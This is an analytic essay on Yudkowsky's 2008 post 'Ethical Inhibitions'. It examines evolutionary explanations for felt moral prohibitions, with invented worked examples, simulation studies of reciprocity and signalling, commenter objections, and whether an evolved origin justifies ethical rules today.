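# Yudkowsky's "Ethical Inhibitions": why evolution might have built a feeling that forbids

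## What does "Ethical Inhibitions" argue?

"Ethical Inhibitions" is a short essay in evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped the human mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, published it on 19 October 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about human error to which he and the economist Robin Hanson were then the main contributors. The essay is about a feeling most people know. Someone alone with another person's silverware, and sure that nobody will ever find out, may still feel that taking it is out of the question. Yudkowsky calls this an ethical inhibition, a felt prohibition on breaking a moral code that seems unconditional to the person who has it and holds even when no one seems to be watching. He asks why natural selection would produce such a feeling, since it seems only to stop people from taking things that would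 benefit them.

"Ethical Inhibitions" is the fifth of eight posts in the *Ethical Injunctions* sequence on LessWrong, the community site that later took over Yudkowsky's posts. By the dates in LessWrong's archive, it came out about twenty hours after "Protected From Myself" and a day before "Ethical Injunctions", the post that gave the sequence its name. In "Protected From Myself", Yudkowsky noticed that honesty had repeatedly left him able to recover from career mistakes he had not foreseen, and he wondered why, since he did not think the universe rewards virtue. In "Ethical Inhibitions", he asks the same question about the whole species. "Ethical Injunctions" then turns to advice. An ethical injunction is a rule against doing a certain thing, even when a person has concluded that it is right. People adopt injunctions deliberately, whereas they find inhibitions already in themselves.

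### Adaptations, groups and rules

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped the ancestors who had it leave more descendants, though it may not help anyone now. LessWrong's *Adaptation Executors* uses taste buds as an example. They evolved when calories were scarce, so cheeseburgers still taste better than lettuce to people who would be healthier eating lettuce. Yudkowsky thinks of moral unease in the same way. People feel it without calculating how to have the most grandchildren, and they can still feel it where it brings no advantage.

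Yudkowsky rejects the most obvious explanation of honesty, that honest tribes did better than dishonest ones. This would be group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it outdo other groups, even if it harms the individual who bears it. He dismisses it in a parenthesis ("it never is"), having given his reasons in 2007 in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. Selfish members of a generous group benefit from the generosity without giving anything themselves, so they outbreed their neighbours. Generosity can spread despite this only if C/B < F_ST, where C is the fitness the giver loses, B is the fitness the receiver gains, and F_ST measures how closely related neighbours are on average. He cites a simulation with groups of 25, in which altruism reduces an individual's fitness by 3% and a group made up wholly of altruists is twice as fit as a wholly selfish one. Altruists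 survive there alongside selfish individuals, but selfishness takes over completely if the groups are twice as large or if altruism reduces fitness by 6%.

"Never" is still too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, G.C. Williams and John Maynard Smith argued in the 1960s that group selection is weak. Frank's *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2025) treats selection as acting at several scales at once, often in opposite directions. Yudkowsky himself allowed in 2007 that everything changes once animals evolve ways to enforce good behaviour on each other. But because he dismisses group selection, he needs an explanation in which a person with the inhibition does better than a person without it.

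Consequentialism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it, is the view that right and wrong depend only on consequences. A deontological rule forbids or requires a kind of act whatever the results in a given case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the clash with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. If nothing else follows from the killing, he should go ahead under a simple consequentialism, but a deontological rule against killing the innocent forbids it. An ethical inhibition feels like a deontological rule, yet natural selection works only by results. Yudkowsky asks how such a process could produce that feeling.

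### Why fear of punishment might not be enough

Yudkowsky notes that what people feel uneasy about varies from tribe to tribe, but the unease itself seems to him to be a human universal with some dedicated machinery in the brain, though he adds that he is not an evolutionary anthropologist. His subject is therefore wider than the avoidance of harm, since a tribe's code can forbid all sorts of things. His examples are mostly of theft, but also include lying and, towards the end, murder for a good cause.

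The obvious explanation for the unease is that groups punish members who break the code, so people whose unease kept them out of trouble had more surviving children than people who felt none. The advantage goes to the individual, so the explanation doesn't require group selection. Yudkowsky concedes that it "may even be the entire answer."

Yudkowsky sees a puzzle in sociopaths, who understand punishment and try to avoid it, apparently without any moral unease. He suggests, "more tentatively than usual", that when the emotion was evolving, our ancestors were already clever enough to recognize what the group punished and fear it. That fear would have kept them honest when there was a real danger of being caught and let them steal when there wasn't. An extra feeling that also stopped them from stealing when it was safe looks like a pure loss.

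Yudkowsky answers that the safe cases were less safe than they looked, because humans naturally underestimate the odds of getting caught. He draws on a post from four days earlier, *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, which argues that every event leaves traces and nobody knows all of them. Suppose someone shows a geologist a pebble and says it came from the beach at Half Moon Bay. The geologist may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock, or not worn enough to have come from a beach, and the liar could not have guarded against this without knowing what geologists know. Similarly, a thief can only count the ways of being caught that he has thought of, and each one he misses makes the true risk higher than his estimate. He might also exaggerate the dangers he does know about, however. Yudkowsky offers no figures on how often thieves or liars misjudge their chances, and he grants that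 plenty of lies never come to light.

The post contains no arithmetic, but an invented case, which is not Yudkowsky's, makes the claim easier to check. Say a theft brings a gain of 1 if it goes unnoticed and a loss of 40 if someone discovers it, in whatever units measure reproductive success. If p is the chance of discovery, the theft is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 40 = 1 − 41p

on average. A thief who puts the risk at 1% gets 0.99 − 0.40 = +0.59 and steals. If the true risk is 5%, the answer is 0.95 − 2.00 = −1.05, and he should have left the spoons alone. Break-even comes at about 2.4%. The thief has done his sum correctly and put the wrong number into it.

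Experience would also be slow to correct a thief who underestimated the risk of getting caught. If the true risk were 5% per theft, about 60% of thieves would get through ten thefts undiscovered, and each would think his low estimate had held up. According to Yudkowsky, those who were caught lost their standing in the tribe, or were exiled or murdered, so they learned of their mistake too late for the lesson to help them much.

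Yudkowsky then argues against himself, suggesting that the assumption about bad forecasts may be unnecessary. It is a standard idea in biology that evolution is "the only long-term consequentialist" and that organisms respond to short-term rewards. Early humans may not have thought reliably about future punishment at all, and so evolved an instinct to obey the code. Today's successful sociopaths would then be a modern exception, because they are cleverer than average, better educated than a hunter-gatherer sociopath, or better placed to change their names and move after a first failure. In this alternative, our ancestors mostly didn't work out the risk, whereas in his own account they did but got it wrong.

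Yudkowsky prefers his own, more complicated version because an ethical inhibition is typically what stops people when they think no one is looking. This doesn't seem to settle the matter, because an instinct that never depended on a forecast would also stop them. LessWrong's *Ethical Injunction*, a wiki page that summarises the sequence, describes the post as "speculative evo psych", much as Yudkowsky does.

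### Why the feeling forbids

The argument so far could apply to any added caution, but Yudkowsky also makes a more distinctive claim about the form the feeling takes. Hunger and lust are weighed against other desires, so a hungry person who wants something else badly enough will skip dinner. An ethical inhibition, he says, is an attempted override. Someone who feels at all that they shouldn't do a thing feels that they *unconditionally* shouldn't. Yudkowsky is describing how the inhibition feels while it lasts, and he accepts that it often fails to stop people, as theft shows.

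Yudkowsky uses a monkey trap to show how an ethical inhibition differs from ordinary caution. A monkey reaches into a hollowed shell for food, closes its fist, and then cannot pull the fist out. It may scream with distress and still not let go. Humans can let go and run because they can foresee what happens to those who stay. But a person with an ethical inhibition feels just as decisively that they must leave the food, even when they foresee no danger. Yudkowsky wonders whether this is an accident of anatomy, with moral emotions having evolved recently and ended up next to the brain circuits that restrain impulses for the sake of the long term. He leaves that open and offers "one possible explanation", that the feeling reflects the statistics of a black-swan bet.

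A black-swan bet is a choice that usually brings a small gain but occasionally causes a large loss, for reasons missing from the chooser's model. Yudkowsky uses the term here without defining it, but explains it a day later in *Ethical Injunctions*. Russian roulette doesn't qualify, because the player knows the odds of disaster and can take them into account. The silverware thief can't account for the person watching from behind the trees, because he has no idea anyone is there. Such losses could be rare and still outweigh the value of the stolen silverware.

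The invented numbers show why an override might do better here than ordinary fear. The thief believes his risk of discovery is 1%, so his fear subtracts 0.4 from the value of the theft when it should subtract 2. Any fear that depends on his estimate will reflect the error in it, but a flat prohibition won't.

This argument supports most of Yudkowsky's claim, but perhaps not the word "unconditionally". Suppose the silverware is worth 10 instead of 1 and everything else stays the same. At the true risk of 5%, the theft is now worth 9.5 − 2 = +7.5, so an ancestor who refused it on principle lost out. Hidden disasters are a good reason for a feeling that does not depend on how safe a person believes he is, but a weaker reason for one that does not depend on how much he stands to gain, unless tribes punished large thefts so much more harshly that they weren't worth the risk either.

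The last step of the argument addresses people who want to do good. Yudkowsky writes that anyone tempted to lie or rob a bank "for the greater good" should remember that the inhibition evolved because such plans backfired on the planner. The plans' effects on strangers played no part in natural selection. If the plans failed often enough to produce a reluctance on selfish grounds alone, then someone who also cares about the strangers has more to lose from a failure and should be even more reluctant. But an altruist also has more to gain from a success, and the discussion of his advice covers whether the conclusion still follows. It also covers his view that the human brain is "corrupted hardware", built to make selfish acts look public-spirited.

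Yudkowsky supports the step with loose historical evidence. He says many people have benefited greatly from crimes they committed for the greater good, but he cannot think of a king who took power by lies and assassination and then ruled wisely, though he assumes there must have been one or two. He also suspects that history books leave out most of those who tried and only hurt themselves.

### In what sense is this a precommitment?

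Yudkowsky never uses the word "precommitment" in the post, but later readers have found it a natural one. A precommitment fixes a choice in advance, so that reasoning at the moment of temptation cannot reopen it. Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said once the singing began. An ethical inhibition does a similar job. When a person stands in front of the silverware and calculates that nobody will know, selection has already fixed the answer, over many generations of ancestors who made the same calculation and suffered for it. Ulysses planned his restraint, whereas nobody chose the inhibition or foresaw the temptation it guards against. Yudkowsky discusses the deliberate version in *Ethical Injunctions*, where he warns against waiting until one is really tempted before trying to work out whether one is smarter than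 one's ethics, and imagines building a rule of this type into an AI.

In Yudkowsky's main explanation, the inhibition in the silverware story helps its holder only by saving him from his own bad forecast, so it would help him even if his neighbours had no idea he had it. By contrast, economists and game theorists often use "commitment" to mean a strategic commitment, which helps its holder because other people can see it and treat him differently. A shopkeeper who believes that a certain clerk would never steal will leave that clerk alone with the till, and the clerk gets the job even if he is an excellent judge of when he could steal safely.

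One passage points the other way. After the silverware example, Yudkowsky remarks that if honourable ancestors had more children *by cooperating with each other*, the gene for honour wiped out the gene for dishonour without any honourable person having to kill a dishonourable one. To cooperate with each other in particular, honourable people must be able to tell who is honourable, and a visible inhibition is then more useful than a hidden one. Yudkowsky does not develop this point or say how much of the inhibition he would attribute to it.

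## Did natural selection produce such an inhibition, and for the reason given?

In the comments, Robin Hanson asked why, if people tended to underestimate their chance of getting caught, evolution hadn't just raised their estimate, which seemed to him "lots simpler than the whole ethical machinery." A would-be thief who perceived a 1% risk as 5% would leave the silverware alone out of ordinary fear, without needing to feel that stealing was forbidden.

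Yudkowsky called this a fair point but guessed that mutations don't easily write knowledge into a brain. People fear snakes, for example, rather than holding an abstract belief that snakes are more dangerous than they would otherwise estimate. Even when the brain does raise an estimate, it does so through an attached emotion. If selection is going to build a feeling anyway, "I just shouldn't" may be easier to build than an unexplained feeling that a room that looks empty isn't, though he granted that the second would be more elegant. Another commenter added that Hanson's correction would have to be narrow, because people who expected to be caught and hurt whatever they did would fight poorly against an enemy tribe.

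The reply answers the charge that Hanson's design is simpler, since what is simple for an engineer may not be simple for a mutation, but it gives no evidence that the prohibition was easier to build. A third design would leave the estimate alone and make getting caught feel worse. Take the invented theft that gains 1 or loses 40, and suppose the true risk is always five times the thief's estimate. A thief whose brain multiplied the estimate by five would refuse whenever the original estimate passed about 0.5%, and so would one whose brain left the estimate alone but felt the loss as 204 instead of 40. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) gives a general model in which a decision maker can become more cautious by believing the danger is likelier, by believing the costs are more lopsided, or by any of infinitely many mixtures of the two. So we can't tell from a person's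 caution alone which of these their brain is doing.

The designs lead to different behavior when the prize is large. Someone who calculates, with a corrected estimate or an inflated loss, will steal once the silverware is valuable enough, while someone under an override won't. Yudkowsky defends the override in his reply as easy to build, but that doesn't explain why refusing a large prize would be advantageous.

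### When an encounter looks like a one-off

The closest formal model of Yudkowsky's bet comes from research on why people are generous even when they are unlikely to be repaid. They give money to anonymous strangers in laboratory games and, in an example from *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, tip waiters in places they never plan to visit again. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) asked whether selection for ordinary reciprocity, in which people help those who help them back, could produce this generosity as a by-product.

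They simulated populations of 500 agents for 10,000 generations. In each generation the agents paired off to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Some pairs met once and others many times. An agent couldn't be sure which kind of pair it was in. It saw only a cue, a number that tended to be higher in repeated pairings. Agents that cooperated played tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. The others always defected.

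In one set of simulations, the agents drew the best possible conclusion from the cue, and their motives evolved. Their probability of cooperating after concluding that an encounter was a one-off started near zero, which is the textbook answer. The benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, and half the pairs met only once. With a cue of middling quality, the conclusion "one-off" was wrong 16% of the time. Agents who reached it still evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated pairings lasted five rounds on average, and 96% of the time when they lasted ten. With a better cue, the conclusion was wrong only 7% of the time, and agents who reached it evolved to cooperate 47% of the time when repeated pairings averaged ten rounds.

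A rough sum shows why. Let helping cost 1 and deliver 3, and suppose the partner is willing to reciprocate. Helping in a one-off encounter wastes 1. Defecting in a ten-round relationship earns 3 and forfeits 10 × (3 − 1) = 20, a net loss of 17. With a 16% chance that the relationship is a long one, cooperating beats defecting by

0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1 = 2.72 − 0.84 = +1.88

This resembles a black-swan bet, except that these agents don't underestimate the chance of the rare outcome. They treat an encounter that is 84% likely to be one-off as simply one-off, and a motive based only on that verdict would ignore the other 16%. An agent that included the 16% in its calculation would choose to cooperate. The evolved motive therefore makes up for a belief that leaves out the remaining uncertainty, whereas Yudkowsky's inhibition makes up for a false belief. Both produce someone who sincerely thinks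 good behaviour won't be repaid and behaves well anyway, which suggests that Yudkowsky didn't need his premise about bad forecasts.

The other set of simulations closely resembles Hanson's proposal. Delton and colleagues fixed the motive, so that agents always defected when they believed an encounter was a one-off, and let the standard of evidence for that belief evolve. The agents became so hard to convince that they cooperated in about 60% of real one-offs and defected in only 1% of repeated encounters. Selection can therefore produce either Hanson's solution or Yudkowsky's, at least in a simulation where either variable can mutate freely. Which one evolved in humans depends on how brains are built, and Yudkowsky only guessed at that.

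The model is about partners who might return, while the silverware thief worries about witnesses. Delton and colleagues think the same reasoning should apply to a person who believes himself unobserved, but they didn't simulate that case. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) likewise suggests that helping strangers may have benefited the helper because people can wrongly believe they are anonymous.

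Matthew Zefferman responded to this result in 2014 with four simulations. Two reproduced the original finding, but in the other two, which used a different mix of strategies, one-off cooperation didn't evolve. He concluded that the explanation needs cultural selection. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains...*, reply that in those two simulations the best opening move is to defect even when the relationship is certain to last. Mistaking a long relationship for a short one then does no harm, so their own model predicts no generosity either. That seems a good defence of the model, but they acknowledge that they assumed reciprocity had already evolved and didn't try to explain it. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a similar assumption, because an inhibition against theft protects the people who have it only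 if the tribe already punishes thieves.

### When it pays not to look

None of this explains a feeling that ignores the size of the possible gain. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) offers an explanation that depends on other people. In its opening example, a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper impresses us, while one who first asks how many pages it has makes us suspicious.

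In their envelope game, one player receives an envelope in each round that contains the size of her temptation to defect, which is usually low and occasionally high. She can open it or leave it sealed, and then she cooperates or defects. Her partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. Let a be her payoff from a round of cooperation and w the chance of another round if the partner stays, so that lasting cooperation is worth a/(1 − w) to her. The low temptation is c_l, the high one c_h, and p is the chance of a low one. If the partner leaves anyone who looks, then cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone, when

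a/(1 − w) ≥ p × c_l + (1 − p) × c_h

She has to compare the value of the relationship with the *average* temptation, because she loses the partner as soon as she finds out the actual one. If the partner doesn't mind her looking, cooperation holds only when the relationship is worth at least as much as the large temptation, a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h. If it is worth less, she will eventually open the envelope, find the large temptation and take it.

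An invented example shows the gap between the two conditions. If a is 1 and w is 0.9, the relationship is worth 10. Suppose the temptation is 2 nine times out of ten and 50 otherwise. The average temptation is 6.8, which is less than 10, so a player who never looks does best to stay honest, while a player who looks will defect when the temptation is 50. If that defection would hurt the partner badly enough, the partner is better off with no relationship than with someone who behaves well only when the temptation is small. Then only people who don't look are worth trusting, and they give up the occasional 50 to earn that trust.

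Hoffman and colleagues also let strategies spread according to their payoffs, from thousands of random starting points. Many populations settled on not looking, but others ended up at universal defection, which is always an equilibrium too. The model therefore shows how such a trait could evolve, but it doesn't show that it had to.

In one variant, looking also reveals how likely the relationship is to continue. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people evolved or learned not to consider who is watching, so that others can count on them when nobody is. That comes close to the feeling about the silverware. It also covers the case that was a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, where the silverware is worth 10 instead of 1. Neighbours have most to fear when the temptation is large, so they would place little trust in someone whose inhibition gave way then.

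This explains the override as a strategic commitment. The economist Robert Frank proposed an explanation of this kind in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions such as love and guilt make people keep promises that narrow self-interest would break, and that other people can see these emotions and choose partners accordingly. Hoffman and colleagues note a criticism of Frank, that someone could evolve to be in love today and defect tomorrow. Their own model lets the player defect at any time. It requires only that she can't look while seeming not to, which they find more realistic because a slow answer, a blush or a telling question can give her away.

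The rival accounts make different predictions about bystanders. If the inhibition only protects its holder from being caught, bystanders should care whether a man returned a lost wallet, but the theory gives no particular reason for them to care how long he thought about it. In an experiment by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, cited by Hoffman and colleagues, people who read about returned wallets judged those who hadn't hesitated more favourably. In another, by Lin and Ong, people cooperated more with someone who had earlier cooperated while believing that nobody could repay it. Both results fit the commitment account, and neither follows from the model of Delton and colleagues, in which agents respond only to what a partner does. The results are weaker evidence about where the inhibition came from, because hesitation is a sign of temptation and sensible people would notice it whatever had shaped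 the feeling.

Yudkowsky's account explains restraint in a person who is entirely alone better than the envelope game does. Someone alone in a room with the silverware can work out the odds without anybody seeing them pause, so the envelope game gives no direct reason to refrain from stealing it. Its defenders would have to say that selection couldn't confine the habit of not calculating to public occasions, or that people who calculate in private eventually show it. On Yudkowsky's account, the inhibition is useful in that room even to someone whose character nobody can read. Delton and colleagues' model predicts a more gradual pattern, with good behaviour declining as the signs of a one-off interaction become more reliable and as there is less to lose. Raihani and Bshary cite several studies in which people cooperated less when they were anonymous or when an interaction was about to end.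 People evidently do weigh the odds at least some of the time, which is hard to reconcile with an inhibition as unconditional as the one Yudkowsky describes.

### Do people underestimate the risk?

The psychological premise can be checked in living people, and one well-known study offers some evidence against it. In *The Illusion of Transparency* (1998), Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec had people lie to a small group and estimate how many listeners would spot the lies. The liars expected to be caught far more often than they were.

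The general claim that "humans naturally underestimate the odds of getting caught" therefore looks doubtful, at least for lies told face to face. But the finding doesn't fully apply to Yudkowsky's thief, who chooses when to steal. He may exaggerate the danger of theft in general and still be too confident about the one occasion that looks safe to him, because he will tend to choose occasions where he has missed something. The liars in the experiment were worried about their faces and voices, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind the evidence a lie leaves in the world, such as the wrong kind of pebble. People could easily overestimate the first danger while overlooking the second.

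Another of the 1998 experiments suggests that the overestimates have a more ordinary cause than the correction Hanson proposed. People who tried to hide their disgust at a foul-tasting drink also overestimated how well observers could detect it, although they had done nothing wrong. Gilovich and colleagues think people start from their own vivid experience of a feeling and don't allow enough for others' lack of it. That would make liars overestimate their chances of being caught even without any history of selection against theft.

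A correction of Hanson's kind might also be a readiness to sense that someone is watching. Psychologists call the tendency to detect other agents on thin evidence hyperactive agency detection. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr ran an experiment with a prime meant to activate this tendency. The prime had no detectable effect on people's choices, but the costs of the different errors did. One failed prime doesn't show that the bias is absent, but the result fits their argument that unequal costs can make people cautious without distorting what they believe.

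*The Evolution of Misbelief*, by McKay and Dennett, might help Yudkowsky. It argues that selection has favoured certain false beliefs for their own sake, namely positive illusions. A thief who overrated his own cunning would underestimate the risk of being caught. That is a possible cause of the underestimation Yudkowsky assumes, but it doesn't measure what risk ancestral thieves expected, and modern experiments can't either. Most people in a small band knew each other, and few people could have taken a missing tool, so the real risk may have been far higher than it is for a thief in a modern city.

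### Groups and upbringing

Several commenters objected to Yudkowsky's dismissal of group selection. Some argued that because human tribes have destroyed one another in war, a tribe with consciences could have replaced a tribe without them. Yudkowsky answered that selection would still mathematically favour the selfish, even if whole bands died out more often than the individuals within them. Raihani and Bshary largely agree with him about genetic group selection, which needs large genetic differences between groups. They consider such differences unrealistic because women carried their genes from group to group.

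The theory's present defenders mostly rely on culture instead. A newcomer keeps her genes but can adopt the local customs, so groups may keep different norms despite migration, and those with more cooperative norms may outcompete others. Once a norm is established, members disposed to follow it escape punishment, so the disposition can spread because it benefits the individual. Yudkowsky's calculations about altruistic genes don't apply to this argument, but Raihani and Bshary describe other problems with it. In some models the tendency to copy the majority hinders the evolution of helping, experiments suggest that people don't copy blindly, and cooperation can vary as much within a culture as between cultures.

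The other complaint was that parents and communities supply the inhibition. One commenter thought evolution had given people a "listen-to-your-parents override", which religious families use to instill more prohibitions than other families do. Another couldn't remember having the feeling that Yudkowsky called universal. Yudkowsky replied that he had already allowed for local codes and assumed only that the emotion was shared. A tribe might have no taboo against killing strangers, but its members would still hesitate to kill one another without the group's approval.

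That reply is compatible with almost everything the commenters said. An inborn readiness to absorb whatever one's elders treat as serious would also produce a shared emotion attached to different moral codes. The remaining disagreement is about whether the inborn mechanism is specific to morality or works equally well for learning to avoid dangers such as poisonous berries, and we can't settle that by pointing to the variety of codes.

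Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, takes a position between the two sides. He warns against treating a private inhibition as the source of a public rule. People raised together may feel no desire for each other, but an incest taboo covers siblings whether or not they grew up together, and it applies to other people's conduct as well as one's own. Yudkowsky mostly avoids this mistake, because in his story the tribe's code comes first and the feeling attaches to it. Cofnas also draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that majorities in early human bands imposed rules by force and so favoured the evolution of a conscience. That is close to the explanation Yudkowsky called obvious and then tried to improve on. Cofnas thinks this process left people with a disposition to acquire a few values that every society has enforced, such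 as restraint in violence against their own group, but that the disposition doesn't amount to a morality without a culture to complete it.

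## Is the inhibition's origin a reason to obey it today?

Even if Yudkowsky is right about where the inhibition came from, a reader who wants to help strangers could reasonably ask what her ancestors' losses have to do with her. People have evolved plenty of feelings that they do better to ignore. Yudkowsky's answer depends partly on a separate reason to follow moral rules, which he had given five days earlier in his post *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

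### Corrupted hardware

The post begins with a rebel who sincerely believes he would rule better than the corrupt people in power, but who behaves much as they did once he has replaced them. Yudkowsky suggests that the rebel never planned this. He inherited both the sincere belief and the later behaviour from ancestors who left more descendants because they went through the same change. Yudkowsky extends the idea to any case in which people evolved to think they are acting for the group while other adaptations turn the act to their own advantage. He calls a brain that works this way corrupted hardware.

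If a person has such a brain, his sense that seizing power is right is weak evidence that it is. He can't see the distortion, because his brain's conclusions look to him like plain facts about the world. Yudkowsky therefore proposes a rule that sounds odd: for the good of the tribe, don't cheat to seize power even when it would benefit the tribe. He considered saying "when it *seems*" to benefit the tribe, but thought would-be rulers would answer that in their case it actually would.

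The rule that the ends don't justify the means makes sense only for minds that err in their own favour. Yudkowsky imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm to others when they act for themselves. They would need a rule that the ends don't *prohibit* the means, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. So he defends the human rule by its results, as "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up". A person asks which habits of thought lead to good results in someone with a brain like hers, and finds that deciding case by case whether to murder does not.

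She can use this to answer a philosopher who poses the trolley problem. In Yudkowsky's version, a train is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push one innocent person into its path. The philosopher stipulates that all of this is certain. She can reply that a human contemplating murder can never be certain of such things, and that pushing would be right only for beings without the human tendency to corruption, such as well-designed AIs. Yudkowsky offers this reply and then calls it "a dodge". He thinks people do get forced into such choices, and he points out that every legal system already makes some tradeoff between jailing innocent people and catching the guilty.

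### Why trust one evolved feeling and not another?

"Ends Don't Justify Means" tells readers to distrust an evolved feeling that a transgression is right, while "Ethical Inhibitions" tells them to trust an evolved feeling that it is wrong. On Yudkowsky's account, natural selection favoured both feelings because they benefited the person who had them. It therefore isn't obvious why readers should treat them differently.

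The best defence I can construct for him looks at what each feeling had to get right.

An ancestor who wrongly believed that his coup would benefit everyone could leave as many children as one who was right, so nothing kept that belief accurate. But an ancestor lost a little each time his inhibition stopped him from taking something he could safely have taken, and he lost a good deal more if he felt no inhibition when someone was watching. Selection would therefore have kept the inhibition roughly in line with the danger to the person who felt it.

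But inhibitions can be self-serving too. Someone who refuses to hide a fugitive on the grounds that it is wrong to break the law may simply be frightened. One commenter on the sequence complained that people tend to choose the injunctions they already wanted an excuse to obey.

The posts also seem to disagree about whether breaking the rules helped our ancestors reproduce. They explain the corruptibility of revolutionaries by saying that ancestors who seized power had more children, but they explain the inhibition by saying that ancestors who broke the rules did worse. Both explanations could be true of different acts, such as a coup by someone strong enough to win it and a petty theft by someone with a reputation to lose. In that case, we can learn little about coups from the inhibition's origin, and the argument against them has to rest on what corrupted rulers do to their subjects.

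### From the transgressor's losses to other people's

Some algebra that isn't in "Ethical Inhibitions" shows what its last step requires, the one from selfish reluctance to an even greater reluctance in altruists. Let p be the chance that a transgression fails, b what the transgressor gains if it succeeds, and c what he loses if it fails. It is a bad bet for him when p × c is greater than (1 − p) × b, which is the same as

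p/(1 − p) > b/c

If Yudkowsky's account is correct, selection shows at most that this held on average, over all the occasions on which ancestors were tempted. Now let B and C be the gain and loss of the people the transgressor means to help. Restraint for their sake requires

p/(1 − p) > B/C

and the evolutionary story contains no information about B/C.

If the chance of failure is 5%, p/(1 − p) is about 0.053. With the earlier figures for the silverware, b/c is 1/40, or 0.025, which is below 0.053, so the theft is a bad bet for the thief. It is also a bad bet for the beneficiaries if they could lose forty times what they might gain. But if they could lose only ten times as much, B/C is 0.1 and the plan is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45 to them, so an altruist would go ahead where a selfish person would refrain.

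The ratio varies widely between plans. C is small when someone fails to steal money for famine relief, because the hungry are mostly no worse off than before. It can be large when a coup fails, because the people it was supposed to free may face a civil war.

Yudkowsky could reply that the beneficiaries face worse odds than the transgressor. He does ask how much *more* often a plan that hurts its author would hurt the people it was meant to help. If q is the beneficiaries' chance of harm and B/C is 1/10, restraint follows once q passes about 9%, less than double the original 5%. Corruption would raise q, since a usurper who wins and then rules for his own benefit has failed everyone else. But q can also be lower than p. If a thief delivers stolen medicine and goes to prison the next day, the patient is still cured. The ancestral losses that Yudkowsky describes came from discovery, so they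 are a poor guide to how often the plans themselves failed.

Harm to the victims also counts. A bank's customers may lose their money even if the robbery goes perfectly, and in the example above, a guaranteed loss to them of more than 0.45 would make the plan harmful overall. Yudkowsky's conclusion is often right for this reason, but this is an ordinary consequentialist reason that doesn't depend on how the inhibition evolved.

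### A feeling that evolved in small bands

The ancestral odds may also be out of date. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest that anyone who wants to enhance an evolved human trait should ask why, if the change would be an improvement, we haven't already evolved that way. A good answer might be that the environment has changed, that we want something other than reproductive success, or that we have tools evolution lacked. Their subject is biomedical enhancement, but the question also applies to overriding an inhibition.

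A person who wants to help strangers can answer that her aims differ from the ones selection rewarded, which Bostrom and Sandberg call value discordance. She can also say that the environment has changed, but some changes weaken the case for the inhibition and others strengthen it. A thief today can move to a city where nobody knows him, and exposure rarely gets him killed. He also leaves fingerprints and bank records, though, and a modern fraud can hurt millions of people instead of a few dozen. It is therefore hard to tell whether the inhibition is now too strong or too weak. Yudkowsky reports that he has had to make his own ethics much stricter than what his parents taught him.

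*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, advises caution when we don't understand the tradeoff that evolution made. One example is drugs that let people sleep less. If sleep only saved energy, we could do with less of it now that food is plentiful, but it has other functions that researchers understand poorly. The inhibition is a similar case. If it evolved to make up for bad forecasts, an excellent forecaster could do without it, but if it evolved because people trust partners who don't calculate, as in the envelope game, even he would lose something by discarding it.

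The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene draw the opposite inference from Yudkowsky's and take the evolved origin of some moral intuitions as a reason to discount them. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Singer thinks the push repels us because our ancestors lived in small groups, where violence happened at close quarters, and he sees no morally important difference between pushing a person and throwing a switch. Greene's brain-imaging work linked the up-close cases to stronger emotional responses, and he suspects much deontological philosophy is a rationalisation of such responses.

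Yudkowsky could accept most of this, since he claims only that the inhibition reflects how often certain plans went wrong, not that it detects moral truth. But the inhibition attaches to whatever the local code forbids, and groups have punished forbidden marriages as well as murder. So a strong feeling that an act is forbidden may be good evidence that the group punishes it but poor evidence that it does harm.

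### Redoing the calculation

In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky himself raises an obvious objection, that someone who knows about corrupted hardware and black-swan bets can include both in the calculation and rob the bank if the result still favors robbery.

Yudkowsky replies that reasoning about one's own reasoning may also be corrupted. The silverware thief shows how this could happen. Having read about hidden dangers, he doubles his estimate of the risk from 1% to 2%, still well short of the true figure, and gets 0.98 − 0.80 = +0.18, so he steals anyway. He has taken the warning into account, but he wants the silverware, and that can bias how large a correction he makes. Yudkowsky also observes that people who think they are smarter than their ethics always argue for more lenience. Honest recalculation should sometimes produce a stricter rule, so this pattern would be good evidence of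 bias, though it rests on his own experience of the people who came to him with such arguments.

In a later post, Yudkowsky imagines someone who often overrules a trusted source of advice. This person seems to be right 90% of the time, but the other 10% of the time does a hundred times as much harm as being right does good. The average result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. An ordinary calculation would lead anyone who knew these figures to stop overruling the advice, so the objector is right that calculation can lead to restraint. A fixed rule does better only if people who know the general figures would still treat themselves as exceptions, which seems likely enough.

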